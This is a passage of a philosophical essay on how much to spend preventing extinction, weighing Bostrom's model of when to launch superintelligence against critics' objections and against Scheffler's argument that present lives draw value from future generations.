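They propose a set of measures that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear agreements and research on AI safety. These would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. If they lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, they would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, this benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.

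The case still holds at a 7% discount rate because the danger is near. That rate cuts the value of a benefit roughly in half over ten years, but would divide it by nearly 900 over a hundred years.

The weakest figure is the 0.1-point reduction, which is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. They think it is cautious and prefer 0.5, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If we also use a 3% discount rate and the department's main value of $11.8 million per life, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. If we count only living Americans and keep the cautious assumptions, the measures break even at a reduction of about 0.08 points, which is only slightly below the 0.1 assumed.

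Their case for preventing pandemics is stronger because it does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches a similar conclusion about AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average person, more than a year of national income per head. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income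 would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade, even if future generations count for nothing.

The best level of spending in this model rises with the danger, from 8.3% of national income for a risk of 0.5% to 15.8% for 1% and 23.2% for 2%. This is the opposite of the paradox of doom, because the danger strikes once and the survivors live out their normal lives. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65% of cases. In a third of cases it was best to spend nothing, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

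These calculations show that prevention is a good use of public money by the standards governments apply to road safety or pollution. But a donor who can help people anywhere could instead fund bednets, which save a life for $4,000. If Shulman and Thornley's measures lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they save about five million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. If they lower it by 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000. Bednets are still much cheaper than the package as a whole, although its best measures may cost much less than the average. A donor who counts only people now alive could therefore support this spending by her government and still give her own money to a malaria charity.

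### What a short horizon leaves unfunded

Refuges are well-stocked shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. A government that counted only present lives would have little reason to build them, because they would save very few of the people now alive. To someone who cares about the far future, those few could matter more than everyone the catastrophe killed, because all later generations might descend from the survivors.

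Strong longtermists would also fund measures that cost present people too much to pass the ordinary test. Shulman and Thornley's examples include permanently isolated colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and large salaries for researchers who agree not to work on dangerous technologies. To pay for these, a government would have to raise taxes or cut pensions, medical care and other spending that does little to prevent extinction, and voters would be unlikely to accept that for long.

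The two approaches also rank dangers differently. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's prospects at 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore an excellent way to save present lives but less effective at preventing extinction. A longtermist would probably shift part of a fixed budget from preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from pandemics and AI.

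Shulman and Thornley expect the remaining difference in extinction risk to be small, because the best measures pass the ordinary test anyway and each further measure has less risk left to remove. They imagine a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Whichever measure is adopted first would remove half a percentage point of risk, and the other would then remove only a quarter of a point.

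But a small difference in risk can still matter enormously to a strong longtermist. If 10²⁴ people are yet to live, failing to remove even a hundredth of a percentage point of avoidable risk means losing 10²⁰ lives on average. She can accept the ordinary test only as a compromise with people who do not share her view, and Shulman and Thornley defend it largely on those grounds. They advise longtermists not to press governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay, partly out of respect for those citizens and partly because people might otherwise refuse to cooperate with longtermists at all.

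Longtermists can still try to persuade people to pay more. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each to protect the far future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on it. Shulman and Thornley think that would be enough to build extensive refuges.

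## Risking extinction because everyone alive will die anyway

Counting only people now alive can support heavy spending to prevent extinction, but it can also support taking a large risk of extinction. Everyone now alive will be dead within about a century, so they might gain from a gamble that could kill them this year if it could also let them live for many centuries.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this argument to superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if untreated, while some critics compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation she will probably die within months. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book against building superintelligence *If Anyone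 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and a superintelligence that served human interests might cure both.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that safety matters far more than speed, because extinction would prevent so many future lives. The new paper adopts a person-affecting view, which leaves those lives out.

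### Forty years or 1,400

People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. The average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy when

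(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even with a 90% risk of immediate death for everyone, people could expect to live another 140 years on average, more than three times the current 40.

The highest risk of extinction worth taking depends on how many years of life success would add. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

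A person-affecting view is short-term only if lives stay short. With ordinary lifespans, someone who holds this view has little reason to look beyond the early 2100s, when almost everyone now alive will be dead. But if the yearly risk of death fell to 1 in 1,400, half of the people alive at the launch would still be alive 970 years later, and nearly half of their expected remaining years would fall more than 1,000 years after the launch. They would have selfish reasons to care about extinction in the year 2500. If a separate extinction risk of 0.1% a year continued after the launch, their average remaining life would be about 580 years instead of 1,400.

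### How long to wait

A patient may put off an operation in the hope of a safer one later. Delaying superintelligence would similarly give researchers time to make it safer, but people would go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom weighs these two effects in his timing model.

In the model, m0 is the hazard rate of death before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5% a year, and m1 is the hazard rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The chance that a launch today would kill everyone is p0, and research lowers that chance at a steady rate r. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year gives an r of about 0.105. The risk at time t is then p0 exp(−rt), and a person's expected remaining years if the launch happens at t are

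E(t) = [1 − exp(−m0t)]/m0 + exp(−m0t) × [1 − p0 exp(−rt)]/m1

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The launch time that makes the total as large as possible is

t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

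Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. The expression in brackets is then 0.5 × 0.130/0.0243, or about 2.68. Its natural logarithm is 0.99, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a wait of about 9.4 years. The risk at launch is 50% divided by 2.68, or about 19%. Waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though roughly a fifth of the people alive today would die before the launch.

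When the risk is 19%, another year of research would lower it by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch and benefited from it. The gain and the loss roughly balance, so further delay stops being worthwhile.

The same formula gives a launch threshold, (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), that does not depend on the starting risk. Someone who starts with an 80% risk should also launch when it falls to 19%, but that takes 13.8 years. Someone who starts at 10% is already below the threshold and should launch immediately.

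An early launch is better when safety research is either very slow or very fast. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, because too many people would die waiting for it to fall. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but it shortens to 3.9 years at 50% and 1.7 years at 90%, because faster research removes most of the danger sooner.

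### Discounting, better lives and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds pure time preference, a better quality of life after the launch, and diminishing value for each extra year of life. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The waiting times come from Bostrom, and the now-or-never limits follow from his formulas.

| Added assumption | Highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never | Wait if a 50% risk falls 10% a year | Risk at that launch | Wait if a 50% risk falls 1% a year |
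|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% | None |
| Pure time preference of 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% | 29 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% | None |
| Extra years are worth less in a longer life | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% | 4.4 years |

A 3% discount rate more than halves the now-or-never limit of 97%, because it shrinks an average of 1,400 more years of life to the equivalent of about 33, and an average of 40 to about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. The 97% limit therefore depends on people caring as much about their lives in the year 3000 as about next year, which many philosophers would call rational, though few people plan that way.

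A higher discount rate can shorten the wait before launch if life afterward would be much better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. With a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if the quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7 if life becomes twice as good.

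The prospect of a better quality of life has a limited effect, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, it is never best to launch while the risk is above about 34%, however good life might become.

Ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390, and the last row accounts for this. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He uses a figure from health economics that makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Without discounting, someone with 40 years left who values life this way would refuse a coin toss between 80 years and immediate death, but would accept one if the prize were 105 years. Anyone who would refuse that toss too is more cautious than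 the model assumes. Someone who thinks 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40 should accept a risk of at most 50%, even without discounting.

### The old, the sick and the poor

People vary widely around the average of 40 years left to live. In the basic model, with a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the best launch time is in about four months for someone with ten years left and in about 13 years for someone with 60. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

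Many theories of justice give extra weight to benefits for those who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this priority generally favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick are among the worst off and cannot wait for better odds. But this conclusion depends on how we decide who is worse off. If having already lived a long time makes a person better off, the young have the stronger claim, and they have more reason to wait.

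On another view, about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. The best wait would then be significantly longer, because the young could lose their chance of a full life while the old had little more to gain. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly due to illness, loneliness and decline, which a successful superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

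### A pause just before the launch

The basic model assumes that superintelligence could be launched today and that safety research advances at a constant pace. Bostrom relaxes both. He expects researchers to make much faster progress once they have the finished system, because they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. The easiest gains would come first, so progress would then slow.

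In one of his scenarios, the technology is five years away and research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, and then 5% a year. If the risk starts at 50%, it has fallen to 39% when the system is ready. The next four months lower it slightly more than the previous five years did. The best pause lasts 1.3 years and lowers the risk to about 20%.

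If developers could also speed up the first stage, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip the five years and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be about 26%, but people would get the benefits five years sooner.

The case for rushing assumes a burst of progress at the end, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. It also assumes that a system built in a hurry would start out more dangerous only because it missed years of safety research. If rushing also led developers to choose a less safe design, they could lose more in the first stage than they regained in the pause.

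Bostrom also considers letting developers decide when to launch as safety test results come in, instead of fixing a date in advance. In his model, a system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. In the five-year scenario, if developers start out very uncertain about the danger, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, testing allows an earlier launch. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

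### What follows for policy

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls the timing of superintelligence, and an attempt to delay it could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or secret military projects. Computing power could build up during a ban, making later progress sudden and harder to control. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

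He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use its lead over competitors for extra safety work, since the pause would end when a rival catches up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, and an international one could stop work from moving abroad, but both carry more risk of lasting too long or giving the authorities too much power.

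Recalculating the timing model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* each year would not lead to endless delay, because the risk falls towards a fixed threshold and each new calculation gives a shorter wait. A commenter in the paper's forum discussion had worried that each calculation would recommend the same wait. Bostrom thinks endless delay could more realistically happen if the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, since each new group may have its own reasons to put off the launch.

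### Children and posterity

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected that the model leaves out much of what existing people want, such as for their children to have happy lives, for the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and he suggests in the paper that the two roughly cancel out. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had left for possible later work.

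A woman's concern for her father may offset her concern for her son, but nothing in the model offsets her wish for humanity to continue. She can hope that there will still be people in the year 2500 while thinking that only existing people matter, because that hope is a preference of an existing person.

A commenter calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk of extinction at launch drops from about 19% to 6%. This is a small sacrifice for a large gain in safety, since people would still expect to live for a thousand years.

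Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone willing to kill others to avoid dying. He argued that governments care about posterity, since they plan hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste, and that any politician would regard worldwide infertility as a catastrophe even if everyone alive stayed happy. He also objected that the paper states some conclusions, including the surgery analogy, without repeating that they depend on a person-affecting view.

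Bostrom had earlier told Kulveit that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible view and was worth examining separately. He replied to Habryka that governments behave more like trustees for their current citizens than like impartial guardians of everyone who might ever live. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for people now alive, and they leave large debts to later generations.

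Both descriptions of governments can be true, because a government may care less about later people and still care whether humanity goes extinct. The evidence on public opinion is also mixed. One defender of the paper cited falling birth rates and the survey in which most people did not judge extinction uniquely bad. But most did when researchers asked them to imagine a much better future.

Habryka added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. On Bostrom's figures, a gamble that kills everyone if it fails raises life expectancy whenever its chance of success is more than about 3%. If several generations in a row had taken such a gamble, humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a serious objection to using life expectancy as the only test, though it does not show that the calculation is wrong.

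The essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that we should judge AI policy by its effects on people alive today, as we judge policies on housing or medicine. It rejects the argument in *Astronomical Waste* that extinction deserves special weight.

### If humanity's survival is the goal

A model that Binder published in 2021, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, gives the answer for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives. As Bostrom explains, Binder weighs the one-off danger of a launch against the background risk of extinction while humanity waits. In the simplest version, a successful launch removes all later danger. If the background risk is M a year and research lowers the risk of a launch at the rate r, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk reaches

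M/(M + r)

Bostrom's threshold uses almost the same formula, with individual mortality in place of extinction. If the background extinction risk M is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 0.9%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 38 years. In Bostrom's basic model, the wait is 9.4 years and the launch risk is then 19%. Most of the gap arises because individuals die at a rate of 2.5% a year, while humanity's background risk is only 0.1%.

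If the background risk of extinction were 1% a year, Binder's threshold would rise to about 9% and the wait would fall to about 17 years. So people who care about humanity's survival also have reason to launch sooner if they believe the world is dangerous without superintelligence. A ruler who expects to lose power or be killed in a war may want to launch much earlier than is best for everyone else.

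Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) presents an economic model. As Bostrom describes it, a planner chooses how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The choice depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which is η in the Ramsey formula.

For example, suppose that each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, and that people initially value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. If η is 1, it is best to use the AI for 40 years, with a total extinction risk of about 33%. If η is 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. With the higher η, the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer, so further growth soon adds too little to their lives to justify the risk of extinction.

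Jones also found that the planner should accept a much higher total risk if the AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes, because extra years of life keep their value for a rich person better than extra income does. Bostrom's high limits likewise depend mainly on longer life, and would be much lower if AI offered only greater wealth.

### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". A surgery patient decides whether to accept the risk, but a launch would impose its risk on everyone. Häggström thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he admits may be too much. He regards the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population as a reasonable minimum.

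Häggström doubts that people would consent. He thinks most would probably refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. One could reply that they misunderstand their own interests, but acting on that reply would mean forcing a possibly fatal treatment on them for their own good. Häggström offers no survey to support his guess, but the burden of showing that people would agree still seems to lie with whoever wants to impose the risk.

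Bostrom had already told Kulveit that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the odds can inform the decision no matter who has the right to make it. He also expected that the processes that decide the outcome would not be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate". He thus defends doing the calculation, but does not say who should decide. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because eight billion patients would undergo a single operation. They would disagree about the best date even if they all accepted the model, and no one could opt out.

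Häggström also calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom publish a case for speed without defending it as his own recommendation. Kulveit had predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

### Killing 97% so that 3% live longer

Bostrom notes in passing that the chance of catastrophe in his model could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A commenter pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would therefore raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. In the now-or-never calculation, this is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the certain killing of billions abhorrent, but the gamble is arguably worse for anyone who cares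 about posterity, because it would probably leave no survivors.

Bostrom answered that he had meant to show only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97% under his assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He suggested that there may also be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to advance. Even if a lottery gave everybody the same chance, some people would live far longer than others, which many people would consider unfair.

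The commenter replied that the problem remains at lower risks. By the same reasoning, launching at a 19% risk is equivalent to a launch certain to kill about 1.5 billion people so that the rest can live much longer. Bostrom's distinctions may explain why the certain deaths seem worse, but they also imply that average life expectancy is not enough to determine whether a launch would be right.

### Fates worse than death

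In the same discussion, a commenter pointed out that superintelligence could leave people alive in conditions worse than death. A small group that controlled it, for instance, might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In Bostrom's models, a launch either kills everyone or gives them long, good lives.

Longer lives would make this danger more serious, because people could suffer for 1,400 years instead of 40. Suppose a year of such suffering would be ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good. Even a launch that could not kill anyone would then lower the expected value of people's lives if it had more than about a 9% chance of this outcome. The factor of ten is arbitrary, but with any similar figure, a modest chance of lasting misery matters much more than the same chance of a quick death.

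A success might also benefit only some people. If a tenth of the population received the new treatments and the rest lived another 40 years, as they would have anyway, people would live another 176 years on average. The highest risk of extinction worth taking for the average person would fall from 97% to 77%, and nine-tenths of the population would bear that risk without living any longer.

### Other ways to live longer

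The surgery analogy assumes that the patient has no other treatment. Several commenters argued that people might live much longer without superintelligence, through ordinary medical research, cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later) or improvements in human intelligence that could let people do better research. One complained that the paper models the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates the chance of a medical breakthrough.

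That chance greatly affects the result. If people now alive had a 20% chance of reaching 1,400 years by other means, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 312 years, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to 78%. Even a modest medical advance would justify waiting longer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If medicine doubled the average remaining life to 80 years, the best wait would rise from about 9 years to 15, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%.

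Bostrom writes that if we became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. In his replies to the commenters, he agrees that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks there is a fair chance that existing preservation methods already work, but notes that hardly anyone uses them. Progress against ageing has been slow, but AI that falls short of superintelligence might speed it up, and he gives this as another reason to pause late, when such AI would be available.

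## Whether present lives and projects keep their value when an end is near

Bostrom's timing model counts a year of life before the launch in full, even if everyone dies at the end of it. This is plainly right for some of what happens in a year. A patient who gets relief from severe pain on Tuesday is better off that day, whatever happens on Friday. But people also spend their years training for careers, looking for cures, and keeping up languages, religions and sciences that began long before them. An approaching end might make these activities worth less, even while people are still alive to do them.

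Some things are good while they last, such as a day without pain or a year with friends. An early end means fewer such days but makes none of them worse. Other things are good mainly as a means to something later, so their value depends on when the end comes. A six-year medical degree that normally leads to 35 years of practice leads to 14 if the world ends in 20 years, and to none if it ends in five. People also value some activities as part of a continuing practice, such as teaching a folk song or adding to an old historical debate. Philosophers disagree most about how an approaching end affects the value of these activities.

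| Activity | No more births, but nobody dies early | Everyone dies in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Relieving pain today | Keeps its full value | Keeps its full value |
| Starting a six-year medical degree | Useful, since an ageing population needs doctors | Four years of practice |
| Research that yields a cancer cure in forty years | Helps only people who are by then over forty | Helps nobody |
| Teaching a folk song to a child | The child can sing it for life but has nobody younger to teach | The child can sing it for ten years |

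An approaching end can also make a project more urgent. Altshuler's *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* gives the example of protecting the African rhino from people. If births stopped, conservationists would need to succeed only until the last humans died, and the rhinos would then be safe from us for good.

### An asteroid and a world without births

In his lectures *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues that much of what we value depends on other people living after us. He uses "afterlife" to mean the continued life of humanity after one's own death, and does not believe in the religious kind. The lectures became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, which includes comments by four other philosophers.

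He first asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. He thinks few of us would be indifferent to this just because we would not be there to see it. A cancer researcher might lose much of her motivation, because a cure may be a long way off and would mostly help people who live later. Political reformers and people thinking of having children might also lose heart.

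The asteroid would kill everyone we love, which alone could explain the horror. Scheffler therefore adds a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Nobody dies early, and humanity ends when the last people die of old age. James imagined people losing interest even in music, food and sex. Scheffler is less sure about those pleasures, but he finds it plausible that people would lose confidence in the value of many activities. He calls this the afterlife conjecture.

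He makes an exception for relief from severe pain, which would matter as much as ever, and he expects friendship to remain important. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square would be no more pointless than before, although people might stop enjoying games once so little else seemed to matter.

Scheffler goes too far when he says that the end of births would make cancer research pointless. Forty years after the last birth, everyone alive would be at least forty, and cancer mostly affects older people. A cure that took a century to find would come too late, but one that took twenty years could help most of the people who had hoped for it.

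### From dismay to dependence

Scheffler's inference has four steps:

1. Everyone now alive will be dead within about a century. We know this, and most of us still find our activities worthwhile.
2. If we learned that nobody else would be born, many of those activities would seem less worthwhile or pointless.
3. Nobody now alive would die any sooner in the second case. It differs from the first only because later people never come to exist.
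4. So our confidence that our activities matter depends more on the existence of future strangers than on our own survival.

He concludes that in this respect humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. He accepts that many people are terrified of death and rarely think about extinction, but he thinks this is because we take humanity's future for granted.

Scheffler thinks the last generation would fear more than growing old with nobody to feed or nurse them. He finds it incredible that people would face the end of humanity calmly even if robots did that work. He also doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would be any more confident in what they did than the people in the novel, who grew up expecting humanity to continue.

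Mark Johnston, in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, objects that a necessary condition for something we value need not matter more to us than the thing itself. Without the Big Bang nobody would have children, but parents do not care more about the Big Bang than about their children. Scheffler had answered a similar point about oxygen by arguing that humanity's survival, unlike oxygen, matters to us in its own right, and that we would see its loss as a reason to care less about other things. This distinguishes humanity's survival from oxygen, but it doesn't show that we care more about humanity's survival than about ourselves or our families.

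Altshuler also objects that the comparison sets a death we have always expected against an extinction that is close and unexpected. Someone who learns that she has a month to live also abandons many projects. We choose our projects knowing that we are mortal, and a cancer researcher can accept that she will not finish because others will carry on. People who had believed themselves immortal might be as shaken to learn that they will die as James's characters are by the end of births. The argument's first step may show how well we have adapted to death rather than how little our survival matters to us. The argument is stronger as evidence that we depend on later people than as a ranking of what we care about most.

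Scheffler also asks whether you would rather die sooner and have humanity survive, or live longer as the only person on earth. He would choose the earlier death without hesitation, but admits that this is largely because he sees little value in a life alone. Niko Kolodny, one of the book's commentators, suggested a version without the loneliness, in which humanity lasts until you die in old age and then ends. According to a reader's notes on the printed comments (2014), Kolodny thinks people would see stronger reasons to choose humanity's survival over their own, though he adds that this concern may ultimately be egoistic.

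### Whether people ought to lose heart

Even if Scheffler is right about how people would react, their reaction might be a mistake. According to Cottingham's review of *Death and the Afterlife*, Susan Wolf, another commentator, accepts that the news would be disorienting but thinks we should eventually "snap out of it". People could still create beautiful things, learn and help one another. Harry Frankfurt similarly argued that the end of humanity need not affect anything we value for its own sake. A composer can find satisfaction in writing a string quartet even if nobody will be alive to hear it a month after her death.

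Altshuler replies by imagining Frankfurt on a desert island with a quill and scroll. Frankfurt knows that the sea will cover the island soon after his death, before anyone can find what he has written. Altshuler suspects that most of us would not bother to write philosophy there, even if we still thought it valuable. But the island has no readers, while a composer in James's world could have an audience for decades. Altshuler recognizes this difference and suggests that we want approval to last because otherwise we cannot tell good work from a passing fashion.

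In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman imagines Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody may photograph it or discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through carving it, she learns that humanity has become infertile. Timmerman thinks Alice would be wrong to value the sculpture less, because the same guests will still see it and enjoy it just as much.

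He also argues that most people work mainly for the benefit of people already alive, and that those who don't could find projects of comparable worth. A researcher whose cure would come too late might turn to caring for dying patients. Her life need not be worse overall, though she could still reasonably lament the end of humanity. This is convincing for nurses, cooks and bus drivers, but less so for a 60-year-old scholar who has devoted her life to one long project and has little time to start another.

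Scheffler separates what people would feel from what they would be justified in feeling. He imagines a powerful being who could either give humanity a future again or give us a drug that made us believe it had one. We would not think the two equally good, so we seem to believe that the value of our activities depends on the future itself. He grants that this belief could be false, and that intellectual work, for example, might keep its value whatever people felt about it. He has less doubt that projects with a distant goal would lose their value, and Wolf and Timmerman mostly agree with him about those projects.

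None of them had evidence about how people would behave. Lerner (2015), in a review of *Death and the Afterlife*, notes that Scheffler cites no psychological research. Lerner also doubts that people in James's world would give up hope of a miracle.

### Why the end of humanity would distress us

Scheffler presented his conclusion as a limit to human egoism. Wolf and Frankfurt answered that if we need later generations to find our own lives worthwhile, we have a self-interested reason to want them. Scheffler replied that it matters little whether we call this egoism, since we would still depend on strangers we will never meet.

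The self-interested version is useful, however, to a planner who counts only people now alive. Suppose that learning that no more children would be born made each remaining year of a person's life a tenth less good. Someone with forty years left would lose the equivalent of four years, even though she would die no sooner. The tenth is only an illustration, but any such loss gives this planner some reason to care about extinction even if it would happen after everyone now alive has died. Johnston points out that this reason may apply only to the next few generations, because people can be confident in what they do without expecting humanity to last a thousand years.

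Seana Shiffrin, another commentator, thinks the worst part of our extinction would be that valuing itself stopped, and that valuable things disappeared for no good reason. Scheffler had stressed our wish to preserve the particular things we value, but she objects that some valuable things ought to end, and that values change over time without causing despair. She would find our extinction less troubling if another rational species came after us and understood what we had cared about and why. Scheffler had allowed in a footnote that such a species might be some consolation, though he doubted it would seem as good as the survival of our own.

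Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, suggests that sympathy could explain much of our distress about humanity's end. The last people would see their projects fail and their friends die, and we can be sorry for them without thinking our own activities have lost their point. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, appeals instead to our attachment to humanity, which does not depend on our contributing to its future.

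The kind of future must matter too. Johnston says he would be just as demoralized if humanity survived only as rival mafias fighting across the galaxy. Lerner reports that Scheffler conceded things might be different if our successors were "thoroughly and irredeemably depraved". On Scheffler's argument, then, preventing extinction helps present people only if they can expect later lives to be worth living.

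### An end billions of years away

Humanity will die out eventually even if it avoids every present danger. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. But if Scheffler is right that Alvy might have a reason to stop if the end came soon after his own death, it is hard to say why a much later end does not also give him one.

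Scheffler suggests that we cannot fit billions of years into our ordinary thinking about what matters, and that we seem to need only that humanity survive for a long and indefinite time after us. He later admitted that he had no solution to the puzzle. Wolf draws the opposite lesson, that if Alvy should do his homework now, he should still do it if the world will end in eighty years.

Johnston shows that if lives can have value only when later lives also have value, then no human life has value. The last generation has no successors, so its lives would have none. The same would then be true of the generation before it, and so on back to the first humans. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. He avoids the conclusion by holding that some things, such as conversation, music and food, are good whatever happens later.

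This collapse does not happen if the value of our lives depends only partly on later generations. Suppose each generation's lives are worth one unit in themselves plus half the worth of the next generation's lives. The last generation's lives are then worth 1, and those of the generation before it are worth 1.5. With ten generations still to come, the value is about 1.999, and it never reaches 2 however many follow. Under this assumption, the end of humanity soon after our deaths would take away nearly half the value of our lives, while an end in 300 years would make almost no difference. This would explain why Alvy is wrong to worry and James's characters are not. It would also mean that our need for successors gives us little reason to plan a thousand years ahead, so a strong longtermist would have to justify such planning by the welfare of the later people.

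In *The Absurd*, Nagel (1971) responds to the claim that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He argues that if so, then by the same reasoning nothing about that time matters now, including the fact that our actions will have stopped mattering. He adds that if it is not enough that our lives matter now, it is unclear how mattering in a million years would help.

This is a good reply to despair about the remote future, but it does not show that we may ignore the people who will live then. Pain in a million years would matter to whoever felt it, and longtermists claim that some present acts will affect such people. The reply also does not help the cancer researcher in Scheffler's asteroid case, whose problem is that there will soon be no patients.

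### Lewis and the atomic bomb

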